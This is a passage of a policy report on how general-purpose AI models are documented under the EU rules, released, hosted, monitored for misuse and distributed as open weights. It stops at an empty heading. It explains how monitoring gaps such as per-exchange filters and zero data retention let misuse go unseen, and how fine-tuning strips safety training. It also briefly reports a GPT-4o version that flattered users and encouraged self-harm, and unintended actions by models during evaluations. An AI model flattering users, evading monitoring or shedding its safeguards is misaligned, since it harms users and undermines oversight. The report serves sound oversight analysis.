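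A model may be worth stealing even when a stronger one is available for free. Attackers with the weights on their own machines can test inputs until they find some that defeat the model's safeguards, then try them on the hosted service. This can put banks or hospitals that depend on the service at risk.

The exemption also makes one company's security duties depend on other companies' releases. When any developer publishes a very capable model for download, every signatory can stop applying the Code's security measures to its weaker models, even if that developer never signed the Code or assessed its own model's risks. This follows from marginal risk, since securing the weaker models wouldn't undo the stronger one's release, but it also lets the least cautious developer lower the standard for the rest.

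### One model, three ways of filling in the form

Suppose the invented model has 250 billion weights and the company trained it on 20 trillion tokens. By the earlier rule of thumb, training took 6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations. At two bytes per weight, the files take up 500 gigabytes. The table shows how the company would complete the form if it only hosted the model, only published the weights under Apache 2.0 (a widely used open-source licence), or did both.

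| Field | Who receives it | Hosted only | Open-weight only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels used in the EU | Authorities | Public API; link to the sign-up page; black-box access | Public repository; link to the download page; weights-level access | Both entries |
| Channels open to downstream providers | Downstream providers | Public API | Public repository | Public API and repository |
| Authenticity | Authorities | Web address of the API | Hash of each weights file | Web address and hashes |
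| Licence | Link for authorities; type for downstream providers | No model licence; terms of service | Apache 2.0; free and open-source | Apache 2.0 for the weights; terms of service for the API |
| Required hardware | Downstream providers | N/A | AI chips with more than 500 gigabytes of memory in total | N/A for the API; the same chips for the download |

The last column can become misleading if the company improves the hosted version in December without publishing the new weights. The hashes will then identify the October files, while the web address leads to the December version. The form has only one authenticity field, so the company should note which version each piece of evidence belongs to. It must also keep the December weights secure, unless a more capable downloadable model exists.

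The Apache licence doesn't exempt this company from the documentation requirements, because the model is above the threshold for systemic risk. If the model were smaller, trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, the company would have to document it in full if it only offered it as a hosted service, but wouldn't have to fill in the form if it published the weights and met the other conditions. It could also sell API access without losing the exemption, as long as the free download remained fully usable, with no purchase required.

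Suppose that the smaller model starts as a hosted service with 12,000 registered business users in the EU, enough to raise the presumption of high impact. The company then publishes the weights, and 5,000 of those businesses close their accounts and run the model on their own servers. The company's count falls to 7,000, although all 12,000 businesses still use the model. The Commission could designate the model as having systemic risk, which would end the exemption and bring back the documentation duties. But companies with no duty to report the model's reach would now hold much of the evidence of it.

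## What developers disclose about release and distribution in practice

Because the EU forms are confidential, the public has to work out a model's release history from what its developer publishes. Large developers are fairly open about where their models are available, but much less so about how many people use them. It is harder to tell how well they report release dates, because the main studies of AI documentation contain little about those dates.

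### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. "Foundation model" means almost the same as "general-purpose AI model". The index has 100 indicators worth one point each. Seven companies wrote reports on their own models, and the team compiled reports on the other six from company websites, model cards, papers and filings with regulators. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 89.4% of them, and settled the rest by discussion. The team then sent the results to the companies, which could correct them or disclose more.

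According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of its own project, 30% of the companies contacted for the index agreed to write a report, down from 74% in 2024. Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple were among those that declined, so they have no score.

A partial answer can earn no points. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google wrote that it had trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of its own chips, with 8,960 in each, but it got no point for hardware because it didn't give the total number. The researchers judge whether an answer is specific enough, but they don't inspect a company's internal records to check whether it is true.

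Eight indicators concern release: the stages of the release, the risk levels at which the company would hold a model back, the rules for numbering and retiring versions, the change log, plans for future models, the five main distribution channels, the terms of use, and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run). Five more concern usage data, such as how much people use the model and in which countries. No indicator covers the release date, so a company could score 100 without publishing one.

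| Company and model | Weights | Release (of 8) | Usage data (of 5) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | 8 | 4 | 95 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Closed | 7 | 5 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Open | 7 | 1 | 66 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | 6 | 3 | 46 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 7 | 0 | 41 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Closed | 6 | 1 | 39 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | 5 | 1 | 35 |
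| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | 5 | 0 | 32 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | 4 | 0 | 31 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open | 5 | 0 | 26 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Closed | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| Midjourney, V7 | Closed | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Closed | 4 | 0 | 14 |

The 13 companies earned 69% of the release points on average, compared with 41% of all points. All of them publish a change log and terms of use, and nine name their main distribution channels. They give up little by disclosing much of this, since customers need to know where to get a model and terms of use help a company defend itself in court.

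Seven companies describe the stages of their releases, sometimes only in general terms. Google, for example, explains that it may begin with internal testing, move on to trusted outside testers and then a small share of its users, and gradually add countries and languages. This general description omits when Gemini 2.5 reached the testers or any particular country.

Companies disclose much less about usage, scoring 25% on average, and none gives detailed figures for how much people use its flagship model. Writer still received a perfect score in this category because the researchers also award points to companies that explain what information they lack and who has it. Writer and IBM sell to other businesses, and both disclosed that they don't know how heavily those businesses use their models.

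### Open and closed developers

The five developers with open weights averaged 50 points, and the eight with closed weights averaged 35. Most of the difference came from information about training data and computing power. The two groups were close on release, with averages of 5.8 and 5.4 points out of eight, and the closed developers did slightly better on usage data. IBM and AI21 Labs raised the open average a good deal. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far better known, all finished in the bottom half.

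Developers of similar models can differ on basic disclosures. Alibaba and DeepSeek got the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators, but Alibaba publishes rules for its version numbers, while DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and xAI do not. In 2024 Amazon told customers that it labelled each of its Titan models with a version number and would notify them of new versions. It published no such rules for its later Nova models, although its cloud service shows each model's lifecycle stage.

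Some of the variation depends on who wrote the report. Companies that wrote their own averaged about twice as many points in total as those that left the work to the researchers. The difference was smaller for release, at 6.3 points against 4.7, probably because companies had already published more of this information. But it isn't always easy to find. For the six companies without their own reports, Wan and colleagues also used an AI agent to search official sources. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant material that the human team had missed.

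Wan and colleagues also found that the average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. This is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it seems, because they replaced or revised all but nine of the indicators, made several stricter, and changed the list of companies. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years got fewer points, and some had withdrawn information they used to publish.

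### Public pages and confidential files

A company with a low score may still keep good records. Mistral earned only three of the eight release points, but it has signed the whole Code of Practice, so it should have its release dates, channels and access levels ready for the AI Office, though the public can't check whether it does. DeepSeek, which hasn't signed, may have fewer of these records, and an exempt open-source developer may have none.

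Code signatories scored 11 points higher on average than the other companies. Wan and colleagues doubt that the Code affected the scores, because it came out midway through their study. The paper discloses that one of them, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the Code.

The scores describe the companies' flagship models as of May 2025. California's SB 53 took effect after that, so release dates for the largest models should now be easier to find.

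The published date may still differ from the one on the EU form. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns developers' documentation into trading cards for comparing models, has separate cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. To customers, these are different products with different launch dates. If OpenAI built them all on the same large pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as one model with one EU market date. An outsider who doesn't know how OpenAI trained them can't tell which dates the form should contain.

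### Documentation on Hugging Face

Many of the millions of models on Hugging Face have little or no documentation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on the site, found that 67% had a model card. Half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, examined the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They used a program that collects what a model's page and files contain and turns it into a bill of materials, a standardised list of a product's components and their origins. The program then rates how complete the list is:

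score = penalty factor × sum over five categories of (fields present ÷ fields in the category × weight of the category)

Model-card information has a weight of 30, links to outside material 10, and the other three categories 20 each. The penalty factor lowers the score when important fields are missing.

The average score was 54 out of 100, but this makes the documentation look more complete than it was, because every model got 20 points, before any penalty, for required fields such as the list's own serial number. On average, only 19.5% of the model-card information was present. About 73% of models had a licence entry and 39% named a dataset. All of them had something in the description field, but for most it was only a placeholder.

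*When Models Meet Users* (2026) reports that Pepe and colleagues had found even less disclosure in a sample of 159,000 models, of which 32% had a specified licence and 14% had disclosed training data. Erfan and colleagues left out rarely downloaded models, which may explain part of the difference. Both studies measured whether information was present, which is easier to automate than checking whether a licence or dataset entry is correct.

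Release dates barely feature in this research. The program that Erfan and colleagues used has five general metadata fields, for purpose, supplier, compliance with standards, domain and degree of autonomy, but none for the release date. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) identifies 11 categories of information that recur in model cards, including architecture, licence and limitations, but not the release date or distribution channels. Some developers may give the date under another heading, and others may rely on the website to show it.

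Hugging Face automatically records when each model's repository was created and last changed. It also identifies each saved state of the repository with a code called a commit hash. Uploaders don't have to enter this information, so it exists even for models without a model card.

### Checking a date from outside

These automatic records are useful evidence, but they describe a repository (a folder of files), which a developer can create privately weeks before making it public. The date of the last change is even less reliable as a guide to when the weights changed. *When Models Meet Users* also summarises work by Laufer and colleagues, who found that later updates increasingly concern documentation and settings. Correcting a spelling mistake in the model card, for example, produces a new commit hash even if the weights files and their hashes stay the same.

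Developers sometimes announce open weights before anyone can download them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) ranks ten leading models as of 1 September and has a separate category for "Weights promised, not shipped". Anyone who relied on such an announcement for the release date and distribution method could get both wrong.

For hosted models, outsiders depend more on developers' change logs and on databases that other organisations maintain. The research group Epoch AI runs an automated web search every week to find new models for its database, and its staff add others by hand. It aims to list major models within two weeks of their release. Its sources include papers, press releases and news reports, so an error in a company's announcement could end up in the database.

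Epoch AI's *Epoch Data on AI Models* also allows less detail than the EU form. Its field list includes one field for the date of "release or publication" and another for the type of access, such as open weights or API-only. If a paper comes out months before the model it describes, either date fits the definition. A single access type also poorly describes a model like DALL·E 2, which gained a second distribution channel after its launch.

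Records of the same model can therefore differ without any of them being wrong. Suppose the company in the invented timeline creates a private Hugging Face repository two weeks before it publishes the weights.

| Record | Date in 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Release date on the EU form | 1 June | Ten US firms got a paid preview |
| Union market release date on the EU form | 5 July | The API opened to EU customers |
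| Public API change log | 5 July | The company announced the API |
| Creation date on Hugging Face | 20 September | Staff set up the private repository |
| Announcement of the open weights | 4 October | Anyone could download the model |

Epoch AI would probably enter 5 July as the release date and list the model as API-only, then change the access type in October. Someone who discovered the model on Hugging Face might think it was first released in September.

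The preview is the hardest event to confirm from outside, because a private API needs no public web page and the company has no reason to list it in a public change log. Unless one of the ten firms mentioned it, outsiders would not know that businesses had been using the model for almost five weeks before its launch.

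## Hosted access: what the host can see, change and withdraw

Every request to a hosted model passes through the host's servers, so the host has a detailed record of a private preview even if the preview leaves no public trace. OpenAI and Anthropic have used such records to uncover influence campaigns, fraud and espionage. The records have gaps, some of which business customers insist on.

### The path of a request

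When a programmer at an insurance firm asks a hosted model to find a bug in some code, the request arrives through an API with a key, a secret code that identifies the account. The host knows which customer is paying and usually which internet address the request came from. It may not know who wrote the question, since one account can serve everyone who uses a company's app.

Hosts can ask for proof of identity. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company may require it when there are signs that access is being resold or used from a country it doesn't serve, such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check. Someone using a stolen API key can avoid suspicion for a while because the requests seem to come from an established customer.

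The request then goes through an input filter, usually a classifier, a program trained to recognise prohibited content. If the filter doesn't block the request, the model answers or refuses, and an output filter checks the result. The host can change any of these parts for all users at once. It can tighten a filter, retrain the model or limit what users receive. Anthropic, for example, now supplies a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, to make the output less useful for training other models.

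The host also logs the exchange. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API requests for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. The logs can contain the prompt, the response and the classifiers' results. Anthropic also normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. If its classifiers flag a chat as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. When users of its consumer apps delete their chats, Anthropic removes them from its systems within 30 days. If users allow training on their chats, Anthropic may keep a version without identifying details for up to five years.

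With the logs, the host can look for patterns across many requests. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a company in China was using Claude to impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps, which the company advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas chatted with at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. The instructions to the model looked like ordinary role-play and the fraud wasn't visible in any single exchange, so a filter that checks one exchange at a time would probably have missed nearly all of it.

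When an account looks suspicious, the host can investigate it, warn the customer, limit how many requests the account sends, or ban it. Cloud companies that resell other developers' models have similar powers. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, may email customers to ask about possible violations and suspend those who don't reply, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A host can also discontinue a model, according to Toh and Jain (2026) in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The programmer's question about the code leads to none of these actions, and the host deletes the text after about a month.

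### What the companies have found

Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or almost 8,000 a day. The company also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or connecting from unsupported countries, so not all of them belonged to dangerous users. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The share may differ among other banned accounts because Anthropic chose cases for which it had enough detail.

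Individual investigations can reveal much more than these totals. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, used AI to rewrite its malware automatically whenever security software detected it. From the group's activity, Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

OpenAI banned the accounts behind two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, which it covered in its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and that its local employees apparently didn't know who was behind it. The Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists and nearly 100 articles, according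 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign material with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI therefore learned about the campaign largely from these reports. They can reveal a campaign's aims and methods, but they are weaker evidence of its success, because the operators may have wanted to impress their superior. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar case, in which accounts running an influence campaign asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed their security precautions.

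The companies report these findings themselves, choose which cases to publish, and can't count the misuse they missed. A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection or stricter rules. Anthropic found almost no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in the cases it published in September 2026. That may be because their safeguards work, but some users also avoid these models. A researcher working on dangerous bird flu viruses, for instance, used only weaker Claude models with fewer safeguards.

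Each host also sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious users often combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models. The dating-app company used Claude for conversation and other developers' models for pictures and suggested replies. Anthropic shared details with those developers, but no host could have seen the whole scheme in its own logs.

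### Detecting a model's imitators

Hosting keeps a model's weights private, but competitors can still send it many questions and train their own models on the answers, a form of distillation. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models or with permission. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing it covertly to American models, extracting billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

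Anthropic published its own findings on seven Chinese companies that month. It gave the total number of exchanges for five of them, counting each request and its response as one exchange.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
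| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The totals are not a sound basis for ranking the companies because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

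Five companies appear in both the advisory and Anthropic's report: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax. The overlap somewhat supports the accusations, though the agencies may have relied on evidence from the American developers. Those developers also compete with the companies they accuse. TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations of this kind.

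Splitting the work over many accounts makes it hard to notice. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days through its 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Xiaomi's average was about 13, which is still fewer than many programmers would send in a morning. Anthropic therefore looks for irregularities in metadata (information about the requests and accounts, rather than their text) and tries to link groups of accounts to one organisation so that it can ban them together. These bans may not work for long. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to other accounts.

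Some copying is even harder to detect. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations that other people had with Claude through intermediaries. Those people asked questions for their own purposes, so their requests wouldn't have looked like an attempt to copy the model.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. As a result, Anthropic received confidential material, including working passwords for a Russian government database, from people who had never chosen to use its service. Claude also reached users through a channel that Anthropic hadn't approved and wouldn't have listed on the EU form.

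### Customers who don't want a log

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let an outside company store what they send to a model. Some have rules about who may see medical records or privileged legal documents, and EU data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary. Hosts therefore offer zero data retention, which means they don't keep prompts and responses after processing a request. OpenAI has to approve each customer for it, and still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that it can review them manually.

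The filters still work under zero retention, but the host has no record of past interactions. OpenAI explains in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for zero-retention customers cover each interaction separately. This makes it much harder to catch someone who spreads a harmful project over a hundred innocent-looking questions.

In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude, and found that the platform used a zero-retention service to hide their requests. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform. The operator returned within days, and the researchers kept using Claude through partners with zero retention.

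OpenAI customers who want their data stored in Europe must first get approval for zero retention or another special arrangement for abuse monitoring. Several of these arrangements keep most or all of the customer's content out of the ordinary logs, so a company that chooses European storage to protect its data may leave less evidence for a European authority to examine.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days' data retention for everyone, even customers with existing zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Business customers objected, and by September the company was relaxing the requirement, as Willing reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). Eligible customers can now temporarily use its top public models without data retention.

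Both companies are working on a compromise in which automated systems look for patterns in logs that the customer controls. In OpenAI's version, the company learns only the type and severity of a problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that sends warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. Such review should work well against a stolen key or a dishonest employee, but it is less reassuring if the customer itself is misusing the model. Anthropic's real-time filters and enforcement systems still apply to these customers, according to *Covered Models*.

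### When another company runs the model

A developer can also sell a closed model through a cloud company. AWS copies the model into accounts that the developer can't enter, so the developer doesn't see customers' prompts, the model's answers or the logs, according to AWS's *Data protection*. The developer's own API and AWS would both appear on the EU form as black-box access, although a different company holds the records in each case.

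Fable 5 was an exception at launch. AWS customers had to agree to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have staff review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Under its later rules, AWS stores the data and doesn't share them with Anthropic.

| How the customer gets the model | Text stored for monitoring | Who stores it | Usual period |
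|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, standard terms | Prompts and responses | OpenAI | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's API, zero retention | None, except flagged images | OpenAI | Until review of the image |
| Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, standard terms | Prompts and responses | Anthropic | At least 30 days |
| Fable 5.1 through AWS, standard terms | Prompts and responses | AWS | Up to 30 days |
| Most OpenAI models through AWS | Only what the classifiers flag | AWS | Up to 30 days |

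Short retention is a particular problem when detection is slow. In one hacking case, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In October 2026 Anthropic reported on unintended actions its models had taken during its own evaluations. One of them took two months to detect and report, even though Anthropic was running the tests. If a customer's requests went unnoticed for that long, the host might already have deleted the text.

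### What reaches a regulator

The host sees how people use a model, but regulators learn only what the host reports or has to hand over. Anthropic expects AI companies to have information about real-world use "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". It shares findings with authorities "where appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to the company.

An official can learn from the EU form that a company offers a model through an API, but not how many requests the filters blocked, how many accounts the company banned or how many customers have zero retention. Published threat reports provide some of the missing information, but a company that publishes many cases may have more misuse than its competitors or may investigate more thoroughly.

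An authority with the legal power to demand logs still has to ask the right company. For Fable 5 traffic through AWS, the right company could have been Anthropic in June 2026 and AWS later that year. If a customer stored its own logs, the authority would have to ask the customer. Under zero retention, the host may have no text to hand over. The authority therefore needs to know which channel the customer used, when, and on what retention terms, but the form covers only the channel.

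### Fine-tuning through an API

To fine-tune a hosted model, customers upload examples of the answers they want, and the host trains an adapted version on its own machines. Customers then send requests to that version through the API. OpenAI keeps the fine-tuning data until the customer deletes it and doesn't offer zero retention for this service.

The host can inspect the fine-tuning examples, test the adapted model, filter its answers and withdraw it. These powers matter because fine-tuning can remove safeguards both through an API and on a downloaded copy. Toh and Jain cite an experiment by Zhan and colleagues, who used a fine-tuning API to remove the safety training from a closed model. A host can detect such an attack and cut off access, but not when the attacker has a downloaded copy.

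Detection isn't guaranteed, however. Toh and Jain also cite Qi and colleagues, who found that even harmless training examples can weaken a model's safeguards. A host that checks only the uploaded examples could therefore approve a harmless file and end up serving a less safe model. The host also has to test each customer's version of the model after training.

### The drawbacks of hosting

The powers that help a host stop misuse also affect its ordinary customers. OpenAI shut down its video generation API on 24 September 2026, and companies with products built on it had to find a replacement or lose the feature. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so its users can change supplier and keep the model. Customers of a closed model can get it only from the developer and its approved resellers, and if they have fine-tuned it, they can't take the adapted weights with them when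 they leave.

Hosts can change the terms as well as the model. Companies that had negotiated zero data retention with Anthropic found in June 2026 that they couldn't use its newest models on those terms. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, though it promises advance written notice.

Customers may also get no notice when the model changes. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers apparently didn't know that another company's model was answering them. A milder problem arises when an honest host updates a filter or the model but keeps the same web address. A firm that tested its product in March may then find in April that the model refuses questions it used to answer, and have no way to restore the earlier version.

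Outside researchers also can't repeat an experiment once the host has retired the version they used. They need an account, which the host can close. OpenAI wants its new monitoring system to catch people who repeatedly probe its safeguards or disguise threats as routine research. Safety researchers also probe safeguards repeatedly, and their requests may look much the same. A host can make exceptions for researchers it has approved, but then it decides who gets to examine its product.

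## Open-weight release: what can no longer be seen or undone

Researchers can examine a downloadable model without the developer's approval, and nobody can cut off their access halfway through an experiment, because the model runs on machines they control. For the same reason, the developer can't see what anyone does with it.

### Five properties that come with the weights

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identifies five ways in which models with widely available weights differ from closed ones. More people can get them, and users can customise them more freely and run them locally. The developer can't withdraw access, and it can't monitor or moderate use. All five differences arise because the model is a file that anyone can copy.

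Access widens because anyone who has the file can pass it on. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved applicants, but people were soon sharing them over peer-to-peer networks. Skill and hardware still limit who can use the largest models.

Anyone who has the weights can customise a model by training it further. A hospital can adapt a model to its doctors' notes, and a university can adapt one to a language with few speakers. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, but they choose the methods and the price. People who have the weights can also remove a model's safeguards.

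The hospital can also run the model on its own servers, so it can process patients' records without sending them to another company and keep using the model when its internet connection fails.

A developer can roll back a hosted model for all its users, but not a model they have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It couldn't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but each user would decide whether to install it. Websites can also take a harmful model down,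 which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users, though not for determined ones.

Developers can't monitor how people use an open-weight model when requests no longer pass through their servers. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between models running on a user's own machine, on rented general-purpose computers, and at companies that specialise in hosting models. By default the developer sees nothing in all three cases, but specialist hosts know which models they are running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them.

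### What stays visible

Developers can still see on Hugging Face how often people download a model, along with a list of derivatives whose uploaders named it as their starting point. The list omits altered models that people keep private or upload without naming the original.

Researchers can sometimes infer undocumented links between models from the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models or test whether two models were trained independently. A developer can also build a watermark into the weights, a pattern that identifies later copies, but nobody has yet made watermarks that reliably survive modification. Both approaches require someone to find the suspicious model first.

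Public forums and incident reports provide other clues, but they depend on people knowing which model was involved, and the victim of a fraudulent email usually doesn't. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers also watch how people abuse comparable hosted models, since users of downloaded ones may be trying the same things. This can alert a developer to a new kind of fraud, but it won't identify the people committing it with downloaded copies.

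The most detailed evidence of how open-weight models are used is in the logs of companies that host them for others. These companies can see much the same things as the hosts of closed models, but they don't have to share what they see with the developer. Records of one model's use may be spread across dozens of companies, and there are none for people who run it privately.

Some misuse is visible because the people responsible publish their work. Casper and colleagues cite findings that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also report that people had altered thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards. Hugging Face and similar sites struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Licences don't help much, because people who upload derivatives often omit the original use restrictions,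 as Tse and colleagues note.

### Counting downloads and derivatives

Two large studies have tried to measure how far open-weight models have spread. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading language models on Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the site's internal records to study 851,000 models of all kinds, including image generators and small classifiers.

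| Measure | Figure | What it covers | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Lambert and Brand | 2.04 billion by March 2026, up from 339 million a year earlier | Requests for the files of leading language models | Misses other sites and internal copies; automated requests inflate it |
| Downloads, Longpre and colleagues | 2.2 billion from June 2020 to August 2025 | At most one download per user per day | Misses other sites, internal copies and models with fewer than 200 downloads |
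| New derivatives, Lambert and Brand | 69% built on Alibaba's Qwen models in February 2026 | Public models that name a tracked model as their base | Misses private and unlabelled models; leaves out versions repackaged for home computers |
| Hosted use, Lambert and Brand | 31% DeepSeek and 27% Xiaomi in January 2026 | Tokens processed by the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter | Misses other hosts, local use and less popular models |

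The two download totals measure different things. If a company's test program fetches the same model 50 times in a day, Lambert and Brand's method can count 50 downloads, while Longpre and colleagues count one. Even counting one download a day can overstate use. vLLM, a popular program for running models, automatically fetches an old Meta model during its own tests, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. For some of their analyses, Longpre and colleagues counted downloads only in a model's first year, which excludes much of the automatic traffic but also any real use of older models.

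A large download total is also weak evidence of how widely people use the most capable models. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia and four other developers combined.

Developers who track only their own pages can miss much of the demand for their models. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing group of intermediaries who compress or adapt other people's models and publish the results. Among models created in the year to August 2025, one of these intermediaries, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account.

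The OpenRouter figures come from a service that gives customers access to models from many companies. They are useful because they measure how much text models process, which downloads can't show. But they are shares of traffic among ten open models on one service, so they don't show what share of all open-weight use passes through hosts. Neither study estimates that share, although it would indicate how much use is logged. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because its selection of models and users is limited and its figures favour models that people can't get through an API elsewhere. Lambert and Brand are more confident in it because it agrees with downloads about the rise of Chinese models. The two measures agree less about companies, since Qwen is far ahead in downloads but DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter.

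### Testing for the worst case

Since a developer can't watch what happens after release, it has to estimate beforehand what people could turn the model into. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained private versions to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking and to stop refusing requests. The assumed attacker had skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

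They compared the altered versions with o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and for biology also with downloadable models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with downloadable models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Clearly better on one test; similar or slightly better on the rest |
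| Biology, four tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available, but wouldn't advance them much. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group found that even the altered versions did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

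The tests show why a published model's refusals are a poor guide to its risk. On one set of questions about biological threats, the version OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored higher than the human experts.

The comparison may overstate what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other downloadable models the same treatment, and those models could probably have done better too. But they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. The hacking results are now the least useful part, because downloadable models have improved a great deal since August 2025.

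The results of pre-release testing depend heavily on the attacker a developer assumes. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time before testing. Two developers could then tell whether their results differ because of the models or because one assumed a lone amateur and the other a well-funded laboratory.

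Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. Meta, for example, published its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

### How long safeguards last

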